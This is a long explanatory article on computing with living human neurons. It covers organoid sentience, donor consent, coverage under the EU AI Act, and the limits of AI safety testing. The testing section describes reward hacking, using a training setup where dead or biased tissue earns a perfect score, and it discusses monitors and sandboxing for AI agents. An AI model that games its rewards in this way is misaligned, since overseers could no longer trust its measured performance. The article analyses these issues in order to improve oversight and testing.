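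The Nuffield Council would not require anyone to find past donors. It asks research institutions and biobanks to review their consent forms and to mention neural organoids where they can realistically foresee such uses, which would help future donors. The topics it suggests for these forms include commercial use, genetic analysis, animal research and clinical applications, but not computing. Participants at Asilomar reached no consensus on the best form of consent, but they agreed that the question needs continuing attention, particularly for new uses like biocomputing.

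Even a donor who agrees to everything can accept risks only for himself. Kataoka and colleagues compare organoids with animals that carry human cells. An ethics committee has to decide separately whether the animal's suffering is justified, because the cell donor's consent does not settle that. The researchers argue that the same would apply to brain organoids if these could be harmed, and that consent must not become an "ethics-wash" for controversial research.

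## Could the tissue come to matter morally?

The limit on what donors can consent to matters only if the tissue has interests of its own. Most scientists who work with organoids are convinced that it does not, according to the 2020 article *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found the same broad agreement in 2026. Researchers disagree much more about what would give the tissue interests and whether anyone would notice the change.

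### Feeling, learning and mattering

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. It is sentient if some of its experiences feel good or bad, as pleasure and pain do. Every sentient being is therefore conscious, but a conscious being may not be sentient, since it could see colours without liking or disliking any of them. Intelligence is the ability to do things such as learn a task, and it may not require consciousness.

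Moral status means mattering morally for one's own sake. Kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour, whereas smashing the neighbour's violin wrongs only the neighbour. In *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, a consensus paper by a working group from the Asia Pacific region, Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that sentience is enough for some moral status. That status can be less than full. Laboratory mice, for example, are sentient, but scientists may still experiment on them if they can justify the harm.

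Experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant is a harder case. If organoids ever become conscious, their first experiences will probably be of this kind, according to *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*. On the view that a life can go well or badly only through good and bad experiences, nobody could harm an organoid that had only neutral experiences.

Skill at a task does not show whether a system matters morally. A program such as a Deep Q-Network can learn Pong. When it misses the ball, the software gives it a score of minus 1, and it adjusts its settings to make the moves that led to the miss less likely. The score is a number in a calculation, and few people would think it cruel to change it to minus 100, although an observer might say that the program hates missing. A newborn baby can certainly be in pain, even though it cannot play Pong.

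If the random pulses that DishBrain's cultures received after a miss merely disrupt connections, they would change a culture's play whether or not it felt anything. In that case, a change in play would not show that the cultures experienced the pulses as punishment.

### One word in the Pong paper

In 2022, Kagan and colleagues proposed that the cultures were sentient in the formal sense of being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A thermostat that learns when a household gets up would arguably meet this definition too.

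In March 2023, the journal *Neuron*, which had published the Pong team's paper, printed an objection from 30 researchers. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* that the paper had set off a wave of positive media coverage and a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Judging by the Pong team's reply, they also accused the team of overselling its results, using unsupported terms and leaving out earlier work.

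Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), defending "sentience" as a technical term. Work on the free energy principle uses "surprise" for a measure of how improbable an input is and "belief" for a probability distribution. The team says it used "sentience" in a similarly limited sense and added a clear definition during peer review. It also cites an analysis that found less than 9% of the response to the original paper was negative. That figure does not answer the objection, since people may have welcomed the paper because they thought the neurons could feel.

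*When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (Birch, 2024) recommends against using "sentience" as the Pong paper does. Jonathan Birch is a philosopher at the London School of Economics whose work on animals helped bring octopuses and crabs under British welfare law. In that law, and in bioethics generally, sentience means the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. A reader used to that meaning would think the Pong paper was classing a dish of neurons as sentient in the same sense as an octopus.

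The team accepted part of the criticism, proposing in its reply that papers include glossaries and that the field agree on standard definitions. Brett Kagan is a joint first author of the 2026 consensus paper, which defines sentience as Birch does and notes that some organoid researchers use the word differently. In New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, he says that the company has moved on from the name DishBrain, and that its cells show no markers of consciousness, only of a structural organisation that "one might call intelligence". This wording avoids the claim about feelings but is not much more precise, since the team counted at least 71 published definitions of intelligence in its reply.

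### What today's tissue lacks

The usual argument that current tissue is not sentient is that it lacks key parts of a person's brain and body. The thalamus, deep in the brain, passes signals from the senses to the cortex and receives signals back. The brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, keeps the cortex awake and drives the cycle of sleeping and waking. The body supplies the senses and gives the brain something to regulate. A flat culture of cortical neurons has no thalamus, brainstem or body. Birch adds that neuroscientists have experimented on small pieces of cortex for many years without anyone suggesting that the pieces might suffer, so anyone who worries about organoids should explain what makes them different.

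The trouble with this list is that researchers keep crossing items off it:

- **Thalamus.** In 2025 researchers joined sensory, spinal, thalamic and cortical organoids to study how signals about pain and touch travel up to the cortex. It is the route that pain takes in a person, but a working route does not show that anything hurts at the end of it.
- **Senses.** One group's organoids grew optic vesicles, the structures from which eyes develop. Others have responded to light through retinal tissue.
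- **Movement.** A year-old organoid, placed next to a mouse's spinal cord and muscle, grew connections into the cord and made the muscle contract.
- **An environment.** A closed loop supplies a simple one.

Self-regulation has changed least. The CL1 keeps its neurons at the right temperature and acidity, but the neurons do not detect a shortage of glucose and act to correct it. Birch knew of no organoid with a sleep-wake cycle. According to the Nuffield Council, a recent type of organoid combines cortical tissue with tissue of the midbrain and hindbrain, the regions that contain the brainstem. It still lacks long-range connections and is far from having a working brainstem.

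So the list is a good reason to think that a flat culture in a CL1 feels nothing. It is less reassuring about the next few years, because a laboratory could in principle add several of the missing parts at once.

### What theories of consciousness imply

Ideally, a theory of consciousness would identify which parts matter, but a recent review counted 22 neurobiological theories. A comparison of six well-known types of theory shows that they have different implications for three kinds of tissue.

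| Theory: what makes a state conscious | Flat culture | Cortical organoid | Trained biocomputer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global workspace: many specialised brain systems can use the information at once | No, it has no specialised systems | No, for the same reason | No, a game does not supply them |
| Recurrent processing: feedback in sensory areas binds features into a perceived object | Probably not | Unclear, as it has cortex-like tissue but nothing to perceive | Unclear, as it gets crude signals about an object |
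| Higher-order theories: the brain represents its own mental states | No | No | No sign of it |
| Midbrain theories: the midbrain combines the state of the body with the state of the world | No | No, unless it includes working midbrain tissue | No, for the same reason |
| Relational theories: experience is an interaction between an organism and its surroundings | No | No | Perhaps, if a dish in a loop counts as an organism |
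| Integrated information theory: the parts of a system affect one another as a whole | Yes, to some degree | Yes, to some degree | Yes, with or without training |

The sharpest conflict is between integrated information theory and the other theories of consciousness. In its full form, it implies that any causally integrated system has some consciousness, which Birch points out would include kidney organoids. He considers this too speculative to guide policy. The theory also doesn't yet explain what makes an experience good or bad, so even its supporters could not infer from it that an organoid suffers.

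This theory raises an unusual problem of how to count conscious subjects. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* explains that, under the theory, the conscious subject is the system in which integration reaches a local maximum, and the parts of that system are not subjects themselves. If two organoids fused into an assembloid and became tightly connected, two subjects could become one. A loosely connected culture could contain several subjects.

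In debates about animals, scientists who locate consciousness in the midbrain tend to attribute it to fish and perhaps insects, while those who locate it in the cortex tend to be sceptical. With cortical organoids, the scientists who locate it in the cortex have more reason to worry, because the organoids contain cortical tissue but no midbrain.

The theories also differ on whether training matters. Connecting a culture to a game is a large step on a relational theory but changes almost nothing on a midbrain theory, under which a laboratory could train a flat culture for years without bringing it any closer to sentience.

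Birch proposes agreeing on which theories of sentience to take seriously instead of waiting for one to prevail. He includes views ranging from the claim that sentience needs brain areas found only in primates to the claim that insects can have it through structures that work like the midbrain. He excludes views that the evidence contradicts, such as a theory that would tie consciousness to the part of the brain with the most neurons. That part is the cerebellum, which has 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion, but people born without one can develop otherwise normal cognition.

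### The case against

The most developed argument that organoids are not conscious comes from two philosophers at Monash University. Croxford and Bayne (2024) argue in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* that precautions require a reasonable suspicion of consciousness, based on assumptions that most experts share. A mere possibility is not enough, because some theory or other makes consciousness possible for plants and language models too. Croxford and Bayne then propose two constraints that they believe most theories of consciousness should accept.

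The first argument is that only a brain with a history of having a body and interacting with the world has a real chance of being conscious. Every brain known to be conscious developed this way, and experience shapes a brain's wiring. People born with cataracts in both eyes who have them removed after the age of ten never see normally, while people who develop cataracts as adults see normally once a surgeon removes them. Dreams are not a counterexample, because a sleeping brain cut off from the world has already had years of contact with it. Croxford and Bayne compare this to reading, which a creature could perhaps learn without ever encountering a written word, though nobody has found one that did.

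The second constraint is that only systems with representations can be conscious, and a representation needs something that uses it as one. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it is not the word "dragon" unless someone or something treats it as a word. Similarly, a pattern of firing in an isolated organoid may resemble activity that represents a face or a sound in a person's brain, but nothing in the organoid uses it that way. By this standard, Croxford and Bayne think a laptop or a self-driving car is a better candidate for consciousness than an organoid.

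The first constraint is weakest in its evidence. All known conscious brains grew up in bodies, but until recently there were no other brains to examine. Croxford and Bayne accept that their argument shifts the burden of proof but does not rule out that the tissue could be conscious. They also accept that integrated information theory and the view that the mind is a non-physical substance are compatible with rejecting the constraint.

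For biocomputers, the more important limit is that the argument covers only "disembodied" organoids, which have no sensory input or motor output. Croxford and Bayne set aside tissue connected to robots or computers as a fundamentally different problem, so their paper gives no direct reassurance about a CL1. Their first constraint even suggests that placing tissue in a closed loop removes an obstacle to consciousness. The 11 human cultures in the main Pong experiment played for an average of about four hours each. A culture that stayed in a loop for the six months that Cortical Labs promises would have about a thousand times as much experience, though still only of a very simple game.

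Their second constraint is harder for a biocomputer to meet. A pulse on a certain electrode represents the ball's position to the programmers who chose the code. It represents the position to the culture only if it guides what the culture does because of what it stands for. A culture that has learned to return the ball comes closer to this than an untrained one, so learning is some evidence of representation, though not of feeling.

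### The case for precaution

Birch uses a different threshold, under which a system is a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is sufficient to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. A system can meet this threshold without anyone believing that it is sentient. A patient whose brainstem has irreversibly stopped working is not a candidate, because no serious theory allows for sentience in that state. This is why surgeons may remove the organs of a registered donor in that condition.

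The same agreement leads to what Birch calls the brainstem rule. Under this rule, an organoid of any size is a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates its arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial substitute for the brainstem would count too. A system without either might still qualify for other reasons.

Biocomputer companies should notice the artificial substitute for a brainstem, because they have a practical motive to control the state of their tissue from outside. The faint light that slowed the drift of mouse cultures is nothing like a brainstem. But if an engineer found that cultures remembered more when software alternated periods of activity and rest, further improvements could move the tissue towards Birch's threshold without anyone intending it.

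Birch argues that tissue might be able to suffer even without a body to injure, since people with phantom pain feel pain in a limb they no longer have. If an organoid developed the brain's pain pathways without their normal inputs, something else might activate them unpredictably.

Croxford and Bayne dispute the midbrain part of this. Birch relies on the neuroscientist Björn Merker and others, who hold that midbrain mechanisms are enough for experience. Croxford and Bayne read Merker as saying that the midbrain produces experience only when it combines information about the body with information about the surroundings. Midbrain tissue with neither kind of information would then be active but not conscious. On Birch's reading, a midbrain organoid that regulated its own sleep and waking would need protection. On theirs, it would need protection only if it also combined the two kinds of information.

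Others would start taking precautions earlier. Croxford and Bayne report that Niikawa and colleagues would treat current organoids as conscious for the time being. The review *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* argues that the growing tendency to dismiss the concern is premature. The bioethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu accept that present organoids need no special protection, but would set limits once an organoid was as developed as a fetus at an age when consciousness becomes plausible.

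Precaution can also do harm. An organoid experiment may replace one on mice, which are certainly sentient, so a ban based on a remote chance of suffering in a dish could increase total suffering. Ishida and colleagues and Birch both make this argument. It is a good one for drug testing but much weaker for computing, because a culture that plays Doom replaces no mice. If such a culture ever became a sentience candidate, its owner would need some other justification for the risk.

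### Markers and how they fail

Researchers need a measurable marker to decide when to take precautions. Any such marker can appear in tissue that feels nothing or be absent from tissue that feels something.

*Brain-like oscillations.* Trujillo and colleagues (2019) grew cortical organoids for ten months and recorded their activity every week. Long quiet periods alternated with short bursts, which became stronger and more frequent. The team then trained a statistical model to estimate premature babies' ages from their brain recordings. When given recordings from organoids older than 25 weeks, the model estimated the organoids' ages better than chance.

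The result is striking but is weak evidence about consciousness. A model that had learned to estimate children's ages from their height would also beat chance at estimating foals' ages, because foals grow too. Croxford and Bayne add that this firing pattern may only be a precondition for later development, and may have no direct role in experience even in babies. A test based on the pattern could wrongly flag an organoid as conscious when it shows the pattern simply because young cortex does. The test could also miss tissue that had experiences accompanied by some other pattern, which is quite possible in an assembloid with no natural counterpart.

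Doctors can send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and record the response with electrodes. A conscious brain tends to respond with a varied pattern that is hard to summarise, while an unconscious one tends to respond with a simple, regular pattern. If 1 stands for an electrode that responds and 0 for one that does not, 1111000011110000 is simple because "four on, four off, twice" describes it completely. An irregular sequence of the same length has no such short description.

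This method doesn't depend on behaviour, so it could in principle work on a chip, but it would be hard to calibrate. Researchers know which scores go with consciousness in humans because people can report that they were awake. Neurons in a dish can't report anything, and the same score may mean something different in a culture of 200,000 neurons than in a brain of 86 billion. A network that is merely irregular could cause a false alarm. Fatigue from repeated stimulation could cause a miss, as could having too few electrodes, because eight can record only a crude pattern.

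Behaviour is the main evidence of consciousness in animals, but its absence proves little. According to Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?*, some unresponsive patients with severe brain injuries show activity in motor areas when asked to think about walking. Consciousness would be even easier to miss in an organoid with no output at all.

In a biocomputer, false alarms are the bigger danger, because the engineer decides what the firing means. If software played a recording of a scream whenever the firing rate doubled, visitors would find the machine distressing even though nothing in the tissue had changed. Swapping the two regions that control a paddle would likewise turn "avoiding" the ball into "chasing" it. Behaviour would be better evidence if the tissue did something its makers had neither built in nor rewarded, such as giving up a learned advantage to avoid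 a certain kind of stimulation. Researchers would still need a control to show that the stimulation had not just disrupted the skill.

*Comparison with animals.* The largest organoids have about as many neurons as a bee, roughly a million. Birch considers bees sentience candidates and uses them to show that small size does not rule out sentience. But an organoid of the same size is not necessarily a candidate. Bees are candidates because their neurons are organised to combine the senses, steer a body and find food, and because they have behaviour to study. An organoid's neurons may only fire in waves. A neuron count would wrongly flag a large lump of unconnected tissue and could miss a small system with a working brainstem.

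Comparing the tissue with a fetus has a similar flaw. Estimates of when a fetus becomes conscious centre on about 25 weeks of gestation, though there is some uncertainty about earlier stages. Harvard's oldest organoids would be far past any such limit by age, but they lack the structure and senses of a child's brain.

Researchers have already tested DishBrain for criticality, a state on the boundary between order and chaos that some scientists had linked to consciousness. Kagan told New Atlas that the cultures showed it strongly while they played Pong, but that closer study showed it to be what any complex system does in a structured environment. He may well be right, but without an independent way to tell whether a dish is conscious, researchers can interpret a result like this either as a failure of the marker or as a sign that the dish might be conscious, depending on what they already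 believe.

McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, describes a further difficulty. Researchers should apparently avoid learning how to tell conscious organoids from others, because success could mean they had made one that can suffer. A partial solution is to test each marker of consciousness on cases where the answer is less disputed, such as sleeping, anaesthetised and waking animals, and then to require several unrelated markers. British advisers on animal welfare took a similar approach to crabs and octopuses, using eight criteria covering both nervous systems and behaviour.

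*Consciousness and the ethics of human brain organoid research* argues that what we can know about an organoid's consciousness is not enough to determine what protections it should have. Even a reliable test for consciousness might show that an organoid has some experience without showing whether that experience is unpleasant, how intense it is, or what would make it stop.

### Reasons that do not depend on feeling

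People also object to some uses of things that cannot feel. Most societies forbid the mistreatment of corpses, for example. Ishida and colleagues discuss several traditions in which an entity's moral worth depends on its relationships as well as on what goes on inside it. In some Indigenous and Eastern philosophies, that worth depends on the entity's role in a wider web of relationships, and Western law gives rights to companies without assuming that they have experiences. A neuronal culture is related to at least one person, its donor.

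Arguments from relationships do not always favour protecting the tissue. Ishida and colleagues cite an argument from African communitarian philosophy that organoids lack moral status. People also treat cultured cells differently from corpses. Laboratories grow and discard human skin and kidney cells every day, and hardly anyone regards this as disrespectful. Anyone who argues from respect therefore has to explain why neurons are special even when they feel nothing, and the most plausible answer is that people associate the brain with identity. That association is a reason to ask donors first, but most of the objection disappears if the donor is happy for his cells to play Doom.

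A different argument concerns the people who use the tissue. Kant thought that cruelty to animals was wrong because it makes people callous towards one another, and some ethicists worry that treating brain tissue carelessly could do the same. There is little evidence that it does. The worry would apply best to someone who enjoyed using a rented culture because they believed it was suffering. That would be disturbing even if the belief was false, but most customers just want to see whether neurons can play a game.

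Concerns about respect lead to different limits than concerns about sentience. Suffering depends on how someone treats the tissue, so a sentient culture would be no better off in a hospital than in a casino if it were treated the same way. If the concern is respect, the purpose matters, and the objection would apply to a flat culture today even if it showed no marker of sentience.

### Is the debate a distraction?

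In *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) argue that speculation about consciousness overshadows more immediate ethical problems. They list problems with using AI models to plan organoid experiments, analyse the results and control the stimulation, and with doctors relying on the output. Ishida and colleagues similarly warn that "red herrings", such as the fear that an organoid could copy its donor's personality, can divert attention from genuine questions. But they also think scientists should take public fears seriously, because a loss of trust can affect funding and regulation.

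The complaint is justified for much of what companies now sell. The gaps in donor consent and in the oversight of remote customers exist whether or not the tissue feels anything, and a regulator with little time should address them first. In the Pong dispute, too, people spent a good deal of effort arguing over a single word when they could have put it into the missing control experiment.

Postponing the question of sentience is less justified for work that extends what the tissue can do. Laboratories can correct consent forms and data errors once someone notices them, at least for future cases. But a laboratory that wants to join cortical tissue to a working midbrain and then train the result has to consider sentience before it starts, because the experiment itself would create any sentience that needed protection.

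## Do AI laws and AI safety tests reach a system made of cells?

Legislators wrote AI laws for machines that make predictions and decisions, and a biocomputer can do both. The European Union's AI Act probably covers a biocomputer whose neurons learn a task, though it would impose few duties on those that companies now sell. AI safety tests are less suited to biocomputers, because testers rely on copying a system, resetting it and running it again, which is harder with living neurons.

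### The definition in the AI Act

Most of the Act's rules apply only to an "AI system", as defined in Article 3. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide that definition into seven elements. DishBrain is a good test of the definition because its software followed fixed rules during play and only the tissue could learn.

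The system must be machine-based. According to the Commission's guidelines, quantum computers meet this condition, "as do biological or organic systems so long as they provide computational capacity". The guidelines give no example of a biological system and do not define computational capacity. But a neuron culture that turns a ball's position into a paddle movement provides at least some computational capacity, and it works only inside a machine with electrodes and software.

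The IT company Conclusion, in *A closer look at the EU AI Act*, calls this reading far-reaching, because human brains also compute. If a brain implant connected someone to an AI system, it could become hard to tell where the artificial intelligence ended. The definition partly resolves this because it covers only systems designed to operate with some autonomy. Engineers designed the arrangement of neurons, electrodes and feedback in a biocomputer, but not the brain of a person with an implant.

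Most of the other elements are easy to meet. The neurons move the paddle without a person specifying each move, which is enough autonomy. The output is a decision that changes a game or moves a robot. The system needs an objective, but it can be implicit, so nobody has to be able to tell the cells to hit the ball. The system doesn't have to adapt after release, so a biocomputer can qualify even if it forgets everything overnight.

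The inference requirement is harder to apply. An AI system must infer from its input how to generate its output, and the Commission links this ability to techniques such as machine learning. It describes reinforcement learning as trial and error in which a system refines its strategy using feedback from its environment, a description that fits the Pong cultures well. Systems that only follow rules written by people fall outside the definition. Some early simulated animals are difficult to classify because the cultures steering them used a fixed response that nobody had written as a rule and the cultures had not learned.

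The Commission also excludes systems whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" could match. Its examples are very simple, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A company could still try to claim this exclusion for a biocomputer, because the Braille classifier did about as well without any organoid. If a court read the exclusion broadly, the Act would not cover a biocomputer until it outperformed such a rule.

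Many biocomputers would qualify as AI systems through their software alone. The pole-balancing system, for instance, has a reinforcement-learning algorithm. IAPP's *Neurotechnologies under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition includes the complex machine-learning programs that neuroscientists use to decode brain signals. The clause on biological systems matters most for designs like DishBrain, where all the learning during use happens in the tissue.

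The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means.

### Few duties follow

The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Biocomputers would mostly be among them.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. DishBrain and the Braille reader would be exempt. A CL1 is harder to exempt because customers can buy or rent it for other purposes.

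The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and to foreign operators if people in the EU use the output. It could therefore apply if a bank in Lyon rented neurons in Melbourne to assess loan applications, even though the neurons never left Australia.

Duties under the Act depend on how a system is used. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It classes other uses as high-risk, including hiring, grading exams and credit scoring, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documents and logs, and make human oversight possible. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

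Of the four markets that Hon Weng Chong named for Cortical Labs, robots are the most likely to bring the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Drug discovery is largely research. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Cybersecurity is not on the list as such, though a safety component for a power grid would be. These classifications would be the same if the company used ordinary chips.

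A high-risk biocomputer would raise a new problem, because its tissue keeps changing after the sale. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, study a similar problem in neuromorphic (brain-like silicon) chips, which can keep learning during use. They conclude that this learning makes audits and certification obsolete.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a company can describe in advance how a high-risk system may change as it learns, and those changes do not require a new assessment. The maker of a silicon chip might manage this by limiting how far the chip's connections can shift, but the maker of a biocomputer would have to predict how living tissue will change over six months and establish whether a replacement culture counts as the same system. If each new culture needed its own assessment, a rack of 20 units, each with its culture replaced at least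 every six months, would need at least 40 assessments a year.

### Why compute thresholds register almost nothing

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). Developers of such models must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents.

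Kashif and colleagues cite a 2023 US executive order with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and New York have since adopted the same threshold in state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers of models above the threshold, with the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws concern models with broad abilities, so a culture that plays one game would be outside them even if it passed the threshold.

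A CL1 would fall far short of the EU's computing threshold. HackerNoon's *I Wired 800,000 Living Neurons Into an LLM*, by the developer of a project called BioLLM, describes renting a CL1 that records from 64 channels, 25,000 times a second each, or 1.6 million readings a second in total. If the software performs 100 operations on each reading to filter out noise and count spikes, it performs 160 million operations a second, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ in the six months that a culture can live. The EU threshold is four billion times higher, so the unit would need about two billion years to reach it.

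A regulator could also try to count the tissue's own activity. Schottlender and colleagues estimate the computing power of a human brain at roughly one exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations a second. Divided among 86 billion neurons, that is about 12 million operations a second per neuron.

| Source of the operations | Per second | In six months | Compared with 10²⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software handling one CL1's signals | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4 billion times too low |
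| One culture of 200,000 neurons | 2.3 × 10¹² | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 270,000 times too low |
| 1,000 such cultures added together | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 270 times too low |
| A whole human brain | 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Above it after 116 days |

These conversions are very rough because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands. If the one-exaflop estimate is right, a single tissue would need more than half as many neurons as a human brain to cross the threshold within six months.

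For today's devices, a count near zero is reasonable. Lawmakers use the amount of computation as a rough sign of dangerous general abilities, and a dish of neurons that plays Pong has none. But the count includes only digital computation, so it would stay near zero however capable the tissue became.

Kashif and colleagues suggest that regulators measure the energy a chip uses for each output. For a biocomputer, that would mostly measure the energy used by pumps and heaters. Thresholds can also miss ordinary software. Hopkins (2025) argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* that the EU's rules for general-purpose models leave out AI models that could help design deadlier pathogens.

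### Testing something that changes

AI developers, government institutes and independent groups test advanced models in broadly similar ways. They keep one version of the model, which is a file of numbers, unchanged during testing and run the same task many times, because a model can respond differently each time. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They also attack the model with inputs meant to defeat its safeguards. Researchers with access to the file can study the model's internal activity. After release, developers collect reports of incidents.

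Repeated runs are the biggest problem in testing living tissue. A software tester can start every run with a fresh copy, so earlier runs cannot influence later ones. In a cell culture, each test may strengthen some connections, weaken others or tire the cells, and nobody can restore the earlier state.

A regulator might want evidence that a tissue-controlled robot fails in fewer than one run in 1,000. If a system completes n independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so the tester would need about 3,000 such runs. With software, 3,000 copies could run at once, but one culture would need 1,000 hours at 20 minutes a run. BioLLM's developer gives cultures two hours of rest for every four hours of stimulation, which would extend the test to about nine weeks. The tissue would have changed by then, but the formula assumes that every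 run tests the same system.

A tester could instead use 300 cultures for ten runs each. The result would describe cultures grown by that method but wouldn't guarantee that any particular one was safe. Manufacturers test other products this way, sampling a batch and releasing the rest if the samples pass. That works if the batch is uniform, but mouse cultures prepared in the same way have turned out to be four different types. A buyer would therefore also need a quick check of the culture that arrived. Barros and colleagues want something like a datasheet for each kind of culture, listing its input and output limits, response to different frequencies and metabolic needs.

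Many tests for dangerous abilities consist of questions or computer tasks, which a dish of neurons cannot attempt. Even on a suitable task, the tester has to bring out the system's best performance, or the result will be falsely reassuring. Before BioLLM's developer connected the culture to a language model, a program spent 35 cycles searching for effective ways to stimulate it, and the number of responsive channels rose from about 9 to 29. A tester who had stopped after the first cycle would have seen much less of what the culture could do.

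Adversarial testing can also damage the tissue, whereas repeated hostile questions do not wear out a language model. The BioLLM developer warns, "Push a culture too hard and you kill it." A tester might then mistake the damage for safe behaviour, because a dead culture produces no dangerous output.

Even a dead culture can get a perfect score. *The Physical Basis of Prediction* (Hill, 2025) proposes three training environments for neural organoids. In the simplest, the organoid controls a point on a line with eight positions. Positions 1 to 5 are safe, and positions 6 to 8 trigger unpredictable pulses. Software moves the point left or right depending on which of two regions fires more spikes.

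In the procedure that Hill sets out, the point starts in the safe zone and stays where it is when the two counts are equal. A dead organoid produces no spikes in either region, so its point never leaves the safe zone, and the software would send it the reward signal for staying there. A living organoid that always fired more on the left would also get a perfect score without learning anything. (A control group with dead tissue would expose the problem at once.)

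AI researchers call this problem reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. With software, they at least know that training pushes the program towards a higher score. With neurons, that link depends on a theory about why tissue should prefer predictable input. The evidence for that theory is inconclusive, so a tester who knows the exact feedback rule may still not know what the tissue is learning.

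The inside of a culture is also difficult to inspect. Kashif and colleagues distinguish black-box audits, in which auditors see only inputs and outputs, from white-box audits, in which they also see a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. A CL1 has no file of weights, and its electrodes pick up only a small part of the culture's activity. Hill describes some substitutes. Researchers can send a test pulse before and after training and compare the responses to see whether connections have become stronger. They can follow hundreds of neurons under a microscope if they first engineer the cells to glow when active. Stains can reveal changes in the synapses, but only in killed and preserved tissue.

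For neuromorphic chips, Kashif and colleagues propose a simple monitor:

weight-change ratio = connections changed in a period / all connections

A sudden rise in the ratio would be a warning sign that the chip was learning more than expected or that someone had tampered with it. Some chips can flag each change automatically, but neurons do not, so an inspector would have to estimate the ratio from repeated test pulses, which may alter the connections.

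Researchers cannot reliably predict what a large AI model will do from its weights, so AI models and living neurons differ less in transparency than it may seem. But researchers can run the same AI model again, which makes up for much of what they do not understand.

### What testers can still do

Testers can examine a robot steered by living tissue as a whole device. They can check whether it stops when a child runs in front of it, even if they do not know what the neurons have learned. Engineers can put a speed limit and an emergency stop between the tissue and the motors. These are ordinary hardware and software, so testers can copy them and run them thousands of times. Cortical Labs advertises that customers can plug in cameras and actuators, the parts that make a machine move. A customer could therefore move a culture from a game to a robot arm, and a test of the first set-up would not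 cover the second.

Logging also works for biocomputers, where it matters more than it does for software. Investigators can replay a software failure by loading the same version, but after a biocomputer fails, the culture may have changed or died, so the log may be the only evidence left. According to Cortical Labs, the CL1 keeps all its recordings on the device. At two bytes per reading, a complete record of 64 channels over six months would take about 50 terabytes, which is large but affordable. Incident reports don't require a repeat run, so the duty to file them could apply unchanged to living tissue.

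*CP2N2* (Fischer, Hariri and Otte, 2026) describes software that sits between remote users and physical neural networks, including living cultures. A user or an AI agent can choose among approved experiments but cannot design the electrical stimulation. Only one user can use a culture at a time. If the culture's health data are out of date, the software will not start an experiment. If the connection fails midway, it records the culture's state as unknown until someone checks.

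Fischer and colleagues tested the design on a simulator from Cortical Labs and on other software models, without living cells. A language model planned the experiments over 160 decisions, sometimes inconsistently, but every action the software carried out stayed within the limits. The design does not protect against a hacked host computer or false sensor readings. Its main idea would still suit a rented biocomputer, because the limits do not depend on the customer or the agent behaving well.

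Sirbu and Floridi (2026) reach a similar view about testing in *An Analysis of the Governance, Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications of Biocomputing*, though they write mainly about computing with DNA and bacteria and leave organoids out. Billions of molecular reactions happen at once in such systems, so nobody can check each step. Sirbu and Floridi recommend statistical sampling, with stricter error limits where mistakes would do more harm. AI testers already work largely this way, since nobody checks each multiplication in a language model.

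### Neurons attached to a language model

BioLLM combined a culture of living neurons with a small language model of about 350 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. At each step, the model proposed several next tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software turned these candidates into patterns of stimulation, recorded the neurons' spikes, and combined the spikes with the model's own probabilities to choose a token.

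The developer then used the results to adjust a second language model. Of 100 samples, 60 passed a filter for coordinated activity in the culture. Training on those 60 could change 819,200 of the second model's 362 million parameters, or 0.23%.

This project produced two things that need different tests. The second model is a file that anyone can download, so testers can copy and attack it like any other model, even though neurons influenced its training. The live combination cannot be reproduced exactly because another culture would respond differently.

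Testers can check whether the neurons matter by replacing their live responses with recorded or shuffled ones. If the text is just as good and safe, tests of the language model alone are probably enough. Barros and colleagues suggest a similar check for systems in which tissue and AI depend on each other. BioLLM's developer reports that the culture responded differently to meaningful and random stimulation, but does not compare the text with and without live neurons. When the system wrote that it felt alone, the developer pointed out that language models often complete text in this way.

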